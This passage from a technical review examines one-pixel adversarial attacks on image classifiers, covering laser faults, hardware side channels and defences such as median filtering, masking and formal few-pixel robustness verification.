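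An attacker with physical access might also corrupt the image while the device is processing it. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* that attacks on a few pixels suit this approach well, because a laser can disturb individual bits but not thousands of pixels at once.

They tested part of the idea in software. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a horse, they used the one-pixel attack to choose ten sensitive pixels, then tried flipping each bit of those pixels in turn. Of the 240 flips, 19 made a ResNet misclassify the image. Flipping the highest bit of a colour value changes it by 128 levels, close to the average change in Su and colleagues' successful attacks, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by one.

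In a separate hardware experiment, Dumont and colleagues used a laser to change chosen bits as a microcontroller read data from its permanent memory. They could turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. On typical microcontrollers, this memory holds the network's weights, while working memory holds the values computed from each image. Other researchers had already shown that lasers can disturb working memory, but Dumont and colleagues didn't alter an image there or run a classifier on the result. The single-bit attack on an image has therefore been shown only in software.

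## Can the hardware leak what the output hides?

A device that returns only a label, or nothing at all, can still leak useful information through side channels such as its power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. One experiment recovered every logit of a small digit classifier from the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller. In a simulation of a different kind of chip, the supply current alone was enough to choose a better pixel to change than a random one. But no published test seems to have used leaked information to run a full single-pixel search on real hardware.

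Removing the scores from the output doesn't stop the leak, because the chip still has to compute the logits. The power it uses to move or multiply a number varies slightly with the number's bits, and some instructions take longer for some values than for others.

### Multiplying with current

Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, studied chips that store a network's weights in a memory crossbar, a grid of wires with a tiny memory device at each crossing. Each device's conductance, or how easily it lets current through, represents a weight.

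To process an image, the chip applies a voltage proportional to one of the image's values to each input wire. The current through the device at each crossing is the voltage multiplied by the device's conductance, so each crossing performs one multiplication. The currents on each output wire add up to the weighted sum that a linear classifier needs for one logit.

Conductance can't be negative, so each weight uses two devices, and the circuit subtracts one current from the other. Merkel assumes that one device of each pair is close to zero, because that uses the least power. A weight of 0.9 is then stored as the pair (0.9, 0) and a weight of −0.9 as (0, 0.9). Both pairs draw the same current from the power supply, since the subtraction comes afterwards. With voltages v₁ to vₙ on the inputs, and in suitable units,

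total current = v₁S₁ + v₂S₂ + … + vₙSₙ

where Sⱼ = |w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + … + |wₘⱼ| is the sum of the absolute weights that connect input j to the m classes.

If every input except j is zero, the total current reveals Sⱼ. Finding all the sums takes one measurement per input, or 784 for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a colour CIFAR-10 image. The attacker has to do this only once per device, because the weights stay the same. The natural input to change is then the one with the largest sum.

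### Three inputs with the same current

The sum of absolute weights is an imperfect guide. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "cat" and "dog", and three of its inputs have these weights.

| Input | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Sum of absolute weights | Change in cat-minus-dog difference per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 | +1.7 |

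Inputs A, B and C all draw the same current. Raising A by one unit changes the difference between the two logits by 1.7, while raising B changes it by only 0.1 because both logits rise almost equally. Raising C changes the difference by as much as raising A, but in the opposite direction, so an attacker who wants to change the classification from cat to dog has to lower C.

The difference between two weights can never be larger than the sum of their absolute values, so an input with a small sum has little influence on a linear classifier. An input with a large sum may also have little influence.

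Training probably makes inputs like B less common. When a single-layer softmax network is trained with plain gradient descent, the changes to an input's weights sum to zero across the classes at each update. If the two weights start near zero, they end up nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as they are for A and C.

### How well the current predicts sensitivity

Merkel compared the sums with the network's sensitivity to each input, which is how much a small change in that input affects the loss (the measure of error that training minimises). The table gives the correlations on test images, where 1 is a perfect match. The linear networks output the weighted sums directly, and the others applied softmax.

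| Images and output | Correlation with one image's sensitivities, on average | Correlation with sensitivities averaged over all images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, softmax | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, linear | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 0.33 | 0.91 |

For an attacker with a particular photograph, the correlation for that photograph matters more than the impressive figures in the last column. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation it explains. For a single image, the sums account for roughly half of the variation in sensitivity in the best MNIST case, and only about a tenth on CIFAR-10.

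The match is looser for single images because the current includes the weights for all ten classes, while an image's sensitivity depends mostly on the weights for the classes it resembles. If a cat looks like a dog, its classification is sensitive to inputs whose "cat" and "dog" weights differ, and the "ship" weights hardly matter.

### Five ways to choose a pixel and a direction

Merkel then changed one pixel in each test image, using five methods.

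| Method | Which pixel | Which direction | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | Random | None |
| Add | Largest sum | Up | Current |
| Subtract | Largest sum | Down | Current |
| Random direction | Largest sum | Random | Current |
| Worst case | Most sensitive for that image | Whichever raises the loss | Gradients |

All three methods that used the current lowered accuracy more than changing a random pixel did. Adding was the most effective of the three and subtracting the least. The size of the benefit depended strongly on the dataset, the loss function and the type of output.

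The three current-based methods choose the same pixel for every image, unlike the search by Su and colleagues. A fixed pixel requires no further queries but can't suit every image. In a single-layer network, raising one input favours the class with the highest weight for that input, so it can't make the network misclassify an image that already belongs to that class.

Merkel doesn't mention limiting the changed value to the valid range. Most of an MNIST image is black, and subtracting from a black pixel gives an invalid value, so a real attacker might not be able to cause all of the measured damage. On CIFAR-10, each input is one of a pixel's three colour values, so changing only the input with the largest sum would alter just one of the three values that a single-pixel attack can change.

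Changing the N pixels with the largest sums tended to work less well as N increased. According to Merkel, this is because the attacker has to guess a direction for each pixel, and the chance of guessing them all correctly is (1/2)ᴺ, or 1 in 16 for four pixels.

The attacker doesn't need to guess the right direction for all four pixels. If the pixels have equal effects, three correct guesses are enough for a net push in the harmful direction, and the chance of getting at least three right is 5 in 16. But the chance of guessing right for a single pixel is 1 in 2, so changing three more helps only if one pixel is too weak to change the classifier's answer. An attacker who can see scores avoids this problem because each score shows whether the last guess was right.

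If the attacker can also read a single-layer linear network's outputs, measuring the current may add nothing, because the attacker can submit an image with one nonzero input and read that input's weight for every class, including its sign. Merkel found that the current was most useful with a moderate number of queries, as extra data for training a substitute network. When the attacker could read the raw outputs, adding the current made attacks on MNIST up to about 20% more effective. On CIFAR-10 the gain was at most about 6%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. These attacks changed every pixel slightly.

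### From one layer to a real network

All of Merkel's results come from simulated single-layer networks on ideal crossbars, without noise or wire resistance. The method for choosing a pixel probably wouldn't carry over to the convolutional networks in most single-pixel experiments. A convolutional layer uses the same filter weights at every position, so apart from edge and stride effects, every pixel in a given colour channel has the same sum. The current could reveal which colour channel has larger weights, but not which part of the image to attack.

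Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, simulated a more realistic chip that spreads a network over many small crossbars. The chip stores each 8-bit weight in two 4-bit devices, one for the upper four bits and one for the lower four, so a larger weight doesn't always draw more current. For example, a weight of 16 is stored as (1, 0) and draws far less current than a weight of 15, which is stored as (0, 15).

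The power use of the separate crossbars still revealed the types, order and sizes of the layers, which was enough to reconstruct the architecture of LeNet. The attacker had to know the chip's design and measure each crossbar's power separately. Knowing the architecture helps an attacker build a substitute network, but doesn't identify a vulnerable pixel. The attack was also simulated, and the survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) concludes that the risks of memory-based computing still need validation on hardware.

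### Logits from electromagnetic emissions

Coqueret and Sentieys attacked a real microcontroller running an 8-bit network that classified MNIST digits. They targeted the final softmax step, so they didn't need to know anything about the earlier layers. The network ran on NNOM, an open-source framework that begins this step by reading every logit to find the largest. Each reading affects the chip's emissions.

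The device's emissions can reveal more than visible scores would. NNOM's softmax ignores any logit more than 8 units below the largest, so the classes with those logits effectively disappear from the probabilities. The emissions still carry information about these classes because the software has to read each logit before it can ignore it. However, the logits are whole numbers from −128 to 127, so a pixel that changes a logit by less than a full step still appears to have no effect.

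The attacker needs physical access to the target and a copy of the same chip. They must also know which software framework the target uses and be able to modify it on the copy. To prepare, the attacker runs known logits through the copy and trains a model to recognise the emissions they produce. Coqueret and Sentieys recorded 1.9 million runs for this. At one byte per sample, the recordings would fill about 59 gigabytes.

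They then compared three ways of reading the target's logits.

| Model of the emissions | Recordings per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical templates | 11 | about 66% |
| Logistic regression | 10 | about 80% |
| Neural network | 5 | 100% |

Success here means recovering a logit's exact value, and the success rate is averaged over the ten logits and ten repetitions. The conditions were favourable because Coqueret and Sentieys marked the start and end of the softmax step for the measuring equipment and compiled the software without optimisation, though they think an attacker could find the step without the markers.

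Coqueret and Sentieys used the recovered logits to run ZOO, which estimates slopes from tiny changes. They report that 100% of the resulting images fooled the device, compared with 57% of images from a substitute network. The 100% counts only finished adversarial images, which fool the target by definition, so it doesn't measure how often the search succeeds. They note that 10,000 steps were sometimes too few to produce such an image.

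They didn't try a single-pixel search, and they changed their images much more than a single-pixel attack could. Their changes had an average L2 length of 7.54. If they measured pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has an L2 length of only 1.

### Is a single-pixel search feasible this way?

Each query now takes five runs of the device instead of one. The table applies this to the earlier query counts for AllConv on the Kaggle CIFAR-10 images, using the speeds of the slowest and fastest boards that Huckelberry and colleagues measured. It leaves out the time needed to save and analyse the recordings.

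| Stage | Queries | Runs of the device | Slowest board | Fastest board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation on a copy | – | 1,900,000 | 5.4 days | 19 hours |
| Average successful search | 16,000 | 80,000 | 5.4 hours | 48 minutes |
| Total per success, including failed searches | 178,000 | 890,000 | 2.5 days | 9 hours |

A patient attacker with physical access to the device could do this. The preparation takes the most effort, but it doesn't depend on the network, so the same model of the emissions could be reused for other networks on the same chip and framework.

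Errors would be a bigger problem than the table suggests. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true error rate of several percent, so a search that takes thousands of readings could include many wrong ones. One wrong reading could leave a useless pixel in differential evolution's population for many generations. Measuring apparent improvements a second time would catch most of these errors with a modest number of extra readings.

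On 32-by-32 images, though, the attacker may not need the logits. Trying every corner colour at every pixel takes 8,192 label-only tests, about a tenth of the runs in an average successful search with recovered logits, and requires no measuring equipment.

Recovered logits would be more useful for large images. At 224 by 224 pixels, a search limited to 10,000 queries, with five recordings per query, would take at most 50,000 runs, while trying all eight corner colours at every pixel would take 401,408. But the small devices in these studies mostly run networks for small images, where the advantage is weakest.

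An attacker could instead try to steal the weights and search for an adversarial pixel on a copy of the network, with no limit on queries. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines a side channel with a network's labels to recover the weights of individual neurons. Side-channel attacks can require many measurements. One power attack reviewed by Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, needed 100,000 recordings to recover nine weights.

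### Timing

The attack in *Timing Black-Box Attacks* (Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino, 2021) uses only the time that a device takes to process an image. On the microcontroller tested, ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero between layers, took two clock cycles longer for a positive value. The total time therefore depends partly on how many neurons are active (have a nonzero output).

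In a simulation, switching randomly chosen neurons on or off lowered the average probability of the correct class, and switching them on lowered it more. The attack therefore tries to activate as many neurons as possible. It raises and lowers each input value in turn, notes which change takes longer to process, and then applies all the slower changes together. The attacker must be able to submit images and time the device, but doesn't need to know the scores or the weights.

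For an MNIST image, testing two directions for 784 pixels at three strengths takes 4,704 queries. Nakai and colleagues compare this with other attacks that don't use scores, which take at least 23,000. The table shows the average change per value at which the classifier made a mistake, for 1,000 images of each kind.

| Images and network | Accuracy before | Timing attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
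| MNIST, fully connected | 97.47% | 41 levels | 89 levels |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 81.96% | 66 levels | 112 levels |

The timing was informative, but these are large changes to nearly every pixel, and Nakai and colleagues didn't look for a single pixel. Their measurements could be used to rank pixels, since each measurement records the effect of changing a single value. But the ranking would have the same weakness as the crossbar current, because the number of active neurons doesn't show which class they support.

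The signal is also tiny, a difference of two cycles, or about 17 nanoseconds, in a run that their figures imply took around 0.2 seconds. It's surprising that a program on an attached computer could detect this. But when they gave ReLU a constant running time, the attack did no better than random noise, which suggests that ReLU was the source. The attack also failed on two faster devices, the Jetson Nano and Google's Coral Edge TPU, probably because they process many neurons at once.

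### Blocking the leak

Nakai and colleagues removed this timing leak by adding two dummy instructions to the faster branch, which took 56 bytes of memory and at most 0.001% more time. Protecting other operations can add much more overhead. Méndez Real and Salvador describe a defence that also made multiplications run in constant time on a small microcontroller, which doubled the time they took.

Constant timing doesn't hide power use or emissions. Masking, a common defence for both, splits each calculation that depends on a secret into random parts. For example, a chip can split a pixel value of 200 into 57 and 143, with a new split each time. If the weight is 0.5, it computes 28.5 and 71.5 separately, and these add up to the correct result, 100. Neither part alone reveals anything about the pixel. ReLU and similar steps are harder to mask because the chip has to find the sign of the total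 without adding the parts together.

Méndez Real and Salvador report results for MaskedNet, a masked network on a programmable chip. An attack recovered weights from 200 recordings when the network was unmasked, but still failed after 100,000 when it was masked. The protected design took twice as long per image and needed 2.7 times as many of the chip's basic logic units, which is a large overhead for a battery-powered sensor.

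MaskedNet protects weights, and Coqueret and Sentieys tested no countermeasure against logit recovery. Removing the softmax step from a device that returns only labels wouldn't be enough, because the device still has to compare the logits to find the largest. Reading the logits in a random order would make it harder to combine five recordings. But if an attacker could read all the values from one recording, the order wouldn't matter for an untargeted attack, because the margin is the gap between the two largest logits.

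Some lower-overhead defences have proved weak. MACPruning randomly skips calculations for pixels that matter little to accuracy, so that recordings of the chip's power use no longer line up. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) built their own version for a small network on a microcontroller. A standard attack recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights they targeted. But the power use also showed which calculations the chip had skipped, and correcting for the skips raised the total to 24. They assumed that the attacker already knew each neuron's preceding weights.

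This defence might even help a single-pixel attacker. The chip never skips an important pixel, and Casalino and colleagues could tell important pixels from unimportant ones by their power pattern. An attacker could test the important ones first, without recovering any weights. Casalino and colleagues argue that rewriting the software to avoid visible branches wouldn't solve the problem, because it comes from treating pixels differently according to importance.

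One defence uses the single-pixel attack itself. *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks* (2020) treats a power recording as the image and one moment in it as the pixel. Differential evolution finds a moment at which added noise makes the attacker's neural network misread the recording. The method is meant for cryptographic chips, but it might also work against the neural network that Coqueret and Sentieys relied on for their best results. An attacker with a copy of the protected device could respond by training a new network on recordings that include the noise.

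## Can the altered pixel be detected, removed or ruled out?

A small median filter removes most isolated extreme pixels and takes little computing time. But it also removes real details one pixel wide, and an attacker who can test changes with the filter in place can look for positions where a change survives. A mathematical proof that no single-pixel change alters the classification is stronger because it covers every colour at every position, however the attacker searches. The published proofs below cover individual images on fairly small networks.

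### What a median filter removes

A 3-by-3 median filter replaces each value in an image with the median of the nine values in the square centered on it. Suppose an attacker has raised the middle value in this patch of the green channel from 107 to 250.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 104 | 103 |
| 99 | 250 | 106 |
| 102 | 105 | 100 |

The values in order are 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, 106 and 250. The fifth is 103, so the filter replaces 250 with 103. It would also have replaced the original 107 with 103, so the attack doesn't change the filtered value here.

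No other value for the altered pixel would have helped the attacker much. When its eight neighbours are sorted from lowest to highest, the fourth is 102 and the fifth is 103, so the median of all nine pixels lies between 102 and 103 whatever the altered pixel's value is.

A three-by-three median filter also erases real details, such as a distant headlight that appears as a single bright pixel. It erases a line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine positions, but keeps a line two pixels wide, which fills six. In a 32-by-32 photograph, a bird's leg or a ship's mast may be only one pixel wide, so filtering probably reduces accuracy more there than on large photographs.

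### Searching through the filter

The filter will often remove a pixel change that an attacker found using an unfiltered copy of the network. But if the attacker queries the filtered system directly, the scores already reflect the filter, as they do a device's other preprocessing, so the search favours changes that survive filtering.

Each pixel lies in nine of the median filter's overlapping 3×3 squares, so changing it can affect nine filtered values in each colour channel. Whatever the pixel's new value, each filtered value stays between the fourth and fifth of the other eight values in its square when they are sorted. The gap between those two values may be a single level in a clear sky and averages 28 levels in pure random noise.

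The filter can let much more through at corners. If a bright square sits on a dark background, the window around the square's corner pixel holds four bright values and five dark ones, so the filter darkens the corner. If the attacker brightens the dark pixel diagonally outside the corner, the window holds five bright values, and the filtered corner changes from dark to bright. The change passes through the filter at full strength but appears one pixel away from the pixel the attacker altered.

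The filter reduces the number of pixel positions an attacker can use but does not eliminate them. Measuring how many images remain vulnerable requires running the attacker's search with the filter in place. Filtering images that have already been attacked is an easier test, and a high recovery rate on it is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who adapts to the filter.

*Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compared four defences on the three architectures that Su and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10. The defences were ordinary data augmentation, random (Gaussian) noise added to the training images, the same kind of noise added at prediction time, and spatial smoothing, which includes median filtering. The best combination depended on the network but always included smoothing. For the all-convolutional network, smoothing worked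 best with ordinary augmentation, which also improved its overall performance. For Network in Network and VGG16, ordinary augmentation slightly worsened performance, and combining smoothing with noise during training was more promising.

Adding noise at prediction time did not work, probably because noise of ten levels leaves a change of 150 levels almost intact. Noise strong enough to hide the altered pixel would also hide much of the picture.

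### Comparing the answers before and after

Feature squeezing uses a filter to detect an attack rather than remove it. The system classifies the image twice, before and after the filter simplifies it, and raises an alarm if the two results differ too much. One way to measure the difference is to add up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. This invented example uses a median filter and three photographs of cats.

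| Photograph | Cat, dog, other before filtering | After filtering | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Attacked, strong effect | 0.41, 0.55, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Attacked, near the boundary | 0.48, 0.50, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.46, 0.02 | 0.08 |

An alarm threshold of 0.5 catches the second photograph but misses the third, whose total is even lower than the untouched one's. This is a serious weakness against single-pixel attacks, because the images they succeed on tend to be near a decision boundary. Comparing the labels before and after filtering would catch the third photograph, whose label changes from "dog" to "cat", but it would also flag any untouched photograph whose label changes when the filter blurs a detail.

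False alarms matter because attacks are presumably rare. If one image in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the operator gets about 500 false alarms for every real attack.

The choice of simplification also matters. Reducing each colour channel from 256 levels to 8 spaces the remaining values about 36 of the original levels apart. This usually erases a 4-level shift across the whole image, but a typical single-pixel change spans three or four of the larger steps and survives.

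Su and colleagues mention two earlier studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues, in which colour reduction and smoothing detected adversarial images well. They describe those successes for adversarial images in general, not for single-pixel ones. They also warn that slightly modified attacks can evade many such detectors. To evade detection here, an attack would have to find a pixel that produces the same wrong answer with and without the filter. That is harder than fooling the classifier in only one of those cases, but the corner example shows that it is possible.

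### Repairing only the suspicious pixel

Filtering the whole image to correct one pixel also blurs thousands of unaltered ones. A more selective defence compares each value with its local median and substitutes the median only if the difference exceeds a threshold. In the patch above, the middle value differs from the median by 147, and the differences elsewhere in a smooth region are presumably small. With a threshold of 60, the defence would repair that pixel and leave the others unchanged.

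An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by keeping the pixel within 60 levels of the local median. The attack otherwise has no limit on colour, so this fairly tight one should lower its success rate, though not to zero. The attack on tumour images, which penalised colours that stood out from their surroundings, still made the classifier miss between 10% and 20% of the mitosis images.

Husnoo and Anwar (2021), in *Do not get fooled*, proposed an image-recovery defence for connected devices that uses a proximal-gradient method. Methods of this type alternate between improving the fit to the data and shrinking parts of the solution towards zero. A standard way to apply them to a damaged image D is to look for two images, L and S, that add up to nearly D and minimise

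‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁

The first term is small when L is made up of a few row and column patterns, as a smooth or regular picture is. The second term adds up the absolute values in S, so it is small when S is mostly zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A lone bright pixel would need an extra pattern in L but only one nonzero entry in S, so it tends to end up in S. The shrinking step helps separate the pixel from ordinary texture. With a threshold of 20, an entry of 147 shrinks to 127 and stays in S, while an entry of 12 becomes zero. After enough rounds, L is the repaired image.

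The method is no better than a median filter at distinguishing an attacker's dot from a real headlight, because both are isolated and bright. It also breaks the whole image down into patterns in every round, which takes far more computation than a median filter and is a drawback on a small device. Morshed and colleagues list selective pixel recovery among the priorities for future research.

### Does filtering slow a real-time system?

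A small median filter should add little delay, although Su and colleagues object that preprocessing every image slows down systems that have to respond in real time. Finding the median of nine numbers takes 19 steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if necessary. A colour CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so filtering it takes about 58,000 steps. The convolutions in a VGG16 need about 313 million multiplications for the same image, more than 5,000 times as many. Both counts grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so the ratio is about the same for a large photograph.

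The filter takes up a larger share of the processing time on a microcontroller running a small network. At ten clock cycles per step and 100 million cycles per second, it would take about 6 milliseconds. The boards that Huckelberry and colleagues timed took roughly 36 to 245 milliseconds per query, so the delay would usually be acceptable even there.

The objection is much stronger against feature squeezing, which runs the whole classifier at least twice on each image. If a device needs most of the time between two camera frames to classify one image, it can't finish a second run before the next frame arrives.

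### A hybrid quantum network

*QShield* changes the classifier instead of the image. A convolutional network extracts features, a quantum circuit with simulated noise turns them into a second set of predictions, and a small network sets how much weight each set gets for that image. The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and OrganAMNIST, a collection of medical images with 11 classes. They covered eight attacks, including the one-pixel attack.

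According to *QShield*, the hybrid networks with entangled circuits kept high accuracy and had substantially lower attack success rates than ordinary networks. The rates include only images that the network had classified correctly.

The one-pixel attack is useful in a test suite for defences because it doesn't use gradients. *QShield* cites an earlier study in which seven of nine defences that hid or distorted gradients failed once attackers adapted, and it calls for adaptive tests of every defence. But the eight attacks it lists are all standard, and none targets the way the hybrid network combines its two predictions.

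*QShield* also counts the extra computation needed to attack the hybrid network as another layer of defence. The benefit is modest if attacks take more computation because the classifier is slower, since every legitimate image has to go through the same circuit. A low success rate for the one-pixel attack may mean either that the network has few vulnerable pixels or that the search missed them.

### Proving that no pixel works

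Exact verification removes this ambiguity by trying to prove that no change to one pixel can alter a given network's classification of a given image.

In the earlier linear example, no colour at the chosen position could lower the margin by more than 0.88, so changing that pixel could not alter the classification of a photograph with a margin of 4. That single calculation covers all 16.8 million colours at that position. Repeating it for the other 1,023 positions would show whether any single-pixel change could alter the classification.

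In a deep network, the verifier calculates the range of possible values layer by layer. Where the network replaces negative values with zero, the verifier encloses the bent function between straight lines, which keeps the calculation simple but makes the calculated range wider than the true one. If the resulting lower limit on the margin is positive, the answer can't change. A negative limit is inconclusive, because the true margin may still be positive.

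*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) was an early attempt to put guaranteed limits on the number of pixels an attacker must change. The number of pixels changed in any adversarial image is an upper limit for the original image. On CIFAR-10, the method's adversarial images changed 2.62 pixels on average. Ruling out a one-pixel attack on a particular image requires a proven lower limit above one.

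### One check for many pixels

A verifier can save time by letting several pixels change at once. Suppose five pixels could lower the margin by at most 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Together they could lower it by at most 3.2, so a photograph with a margin of 4 is safe even if all five change. This single check rules out five single-pixel attacks, ten attacks on pairs and attacks on any larger combination of the five.

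For single-pixel attacks, the groups only have to include every pixel once, so 32 groups of 32 cover a CIFAR-10 image. For two-pixel attacks, every pair of pixels has to appear together in at least one group. A collection of groups with this property is called a covering design. With seven pixels there are 21 pairs, and these seven groups cover them all:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

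The saving grows quickly with the number of altered pixels. A 28-by-28 MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five, far too many to check one by one.

Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen introduced in 2023, was the first exact verifier to use covering designs in this way. It works as follows:

1. Check random groups of different sizes, to estimate how often each size succeeds and how long it takes.
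2. Choose the group size with the lowest expected total time, and cover the image with groups of that size.
3. Check every group. If one fails, cover it with smaller groups and check those.
4. If a group has shrunk to the number of pixels the attacker may change and still fails, pass it to a slower exact solver, which either finds an adversarial image or proves that none exists.

Its successor CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), allows groups of different sizes in the same cover and picks the cover predicted to need the least computation.

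Both verifiers checked each group as if all its pixels could change at once, which is too pessimistic. In the five-pixel example, a photograph with a margin of 2 would fail the check, although no single pixel can lower its margin by more than 0.9. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, counted only the largest drops, one for each pixel the attacker can change. For a one-pixel attack, the margin stays at 1.1 or more, so the check succeeds. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, this made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times faster.

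### What the verifiers proved

The table gives Calzone's exact single-pixel results for the first 100 test images of each collection, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report them. The last column shows how many images their faster bound could prove safe in one check of the whole image, without groups.

| Images and network | Classified correctly | Proved safe from any single-pixel change | Vulnerable | Proved safe in one check |
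|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×200 PGD | 99 | 97 | 2 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 3 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall PGD | 94 | 93 | 1 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMed PGD | 99 | 94 | 5 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 3 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmall PGD | 83 | 75 | 8 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMed PGD | 86 | 83 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall PGD | 70 | 61 | 9 | 0 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. Most of the MNIST rates are close to the 2.16% that *AESOP* found by trying every grey level at every pixel. On CIFAR-10, 13% of the correctly classified images were vulnerable. Grouping matters because a single check of the whole image proved nothing for half of the networks (last column).

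Calzone typically took a few minutes to verify an image, and its hardest five-pixel cases took a few hours. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the faster bound on eight data-centre graphics processors and allowed five hours per image. Verification this slow is practical for auditing a network before release, but not for checking each image a camera takes.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) made few-pixel proofs faster still. When a check fails, its verifier can assume that one particular pixel is among those changed and then put a tighter limit on the rest. It estimates whether this method or a covering design will be quicker. With a 30-minute limit, it proved 641 of 740 five-pixel cases, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the faster bound and 100 for the original CoVerD.

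These networks are small. The largest that Deng and colleagues tested has 34,688 neurons, while the convolutional layers of a standard VGG16 have about 276,000 for a CIFAR-10 image and 13.5 million for a 224-by-224 photograph. In larger networks, the calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they prove nothing. For single-pixel attacks, this is a bigger problem than the number of positions, which grows only in proportion to the image's area.

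### How a proof differs from a failed attack

Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero, the gradient attack, and then tried to verify only the images where it failed. This table shows the results for a fully connected MNIST network with 1,000 neurons, which classified 99 of 100 images correctly.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Attack found an adversarial image | Proved safe | Neither | Average time per proof |
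|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 91 | 0 | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 17 | 81 | 1 | 82 seconds |
| 5 | 31 | 47 | 21 | 192 seconds |
| 6 | 40 | 13 | 46 | 401 seconds |

With three pixels, every image that survived the attack really was safe. With six, the attack failed on 59 images, but the verifier could prove only 13 of them safe. Anyone who reported the other 46 as robust would be relying on the attack's having missed nothing. (The average times leave out the images without a proof.)

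A failed single-pixel search is usually weaker evidence that no adversarial pixel exists than a failed run of σ-zero, because the search doesn't use gradients and often stops after a few hundred or a few thousand queries. A proof that no such pixel exists doesn't depend on a search, so it holds whether the attacker sees labels, scores or gradients.

A proof covers only the image and network that the verifier analysed. Rounding the weights for a small device produces a different network, which needs its own proof. The proof's limit on altered pixels also applies to the image entering the network. A camera's demosaicing step can spread one faulty sensor element over nine of those pixels, more than any of these experiments allowed.

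Voting can provide another kind of guarantee. Deng and colleagues mention methods that remove parts of the image before classifying it, which give strong guarantees but slow the classifier considerably. Suppose a system classifies many copies of a CIFAR-10 image, each showing only 75 randomly chosen pixels, and returns the most common answer. Any given pixel appears in about 7.3% of the copies, so changing it can move at most 7.3% of the votes from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner leads by more than 14.6 percentage points, no single pixel can change the result. A system that tests only a sample of the possible copies must also allow for sampling error.

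### Does training help?

The most common way to train a robust network is to include adversarial images in the training data, usually with every pixel changed slightly. A linear classifier that resisted these dense attacks would almost certainly resist single-pixel attacks too. By the earlier calculation, the weight differences at one CIFAR-10 pixel must be 16 times the average to match a shift of 4 levels in every input, and 32 times the average to match a shift of 8.

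Deep networks offer no such guarantee, because a large colour change also alters the effective weights. The exact results allow a small test of whether training against dense attacks still helps. ConvSmall and ConvSmall PGD are versions of the same MNIST network, but only the second was trained on images altered by PGD, a dense attack. The verifier found 3 vulnerable images out of 98 for ConvSmall and 1 out of 94 for ConvSmall PGD, a difference that could easily be chance. ConvSmall PGD also misclassified more unaltered images, so it was both correct and safe on 93 of the 100 images, compared with 95 for ConvSmall.

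Deng and colleagues' attack results for what appear to be the same two networks support the same conclusion. By changing up to five pixels, σ-zero fooled the ordinary version on 25 of 98 images and the PGD version on 27 of 94.

On CIFAR-10, the 13% rate for ConvSmall PGD is lower than the 23% to 35% that Su and colleagues found on ordinary networks. However, ConvSmall PGD classified only 70 of 100 images correctly, and only 61 were both correctly classified and safe. AllConv's accuracy and attack rate imply about 67 such images per 100, though this may be too high because the search may have missed some vulnerable pixels.

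Training directly against sparse changes is an alternative, but Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan gained only 1–2% from it. Deng and colleagues trained the 1,000-neuron network in the last table further against few-pixel changes, which made it easier to verify but not noticeably harder to attack. With six pixels allowed, σ-zero found adversarial images for 40 of 99 correctly classified images before this training and 40 of 100 after it. The number of images that the verifier could prove safe rose from 13 to 29.
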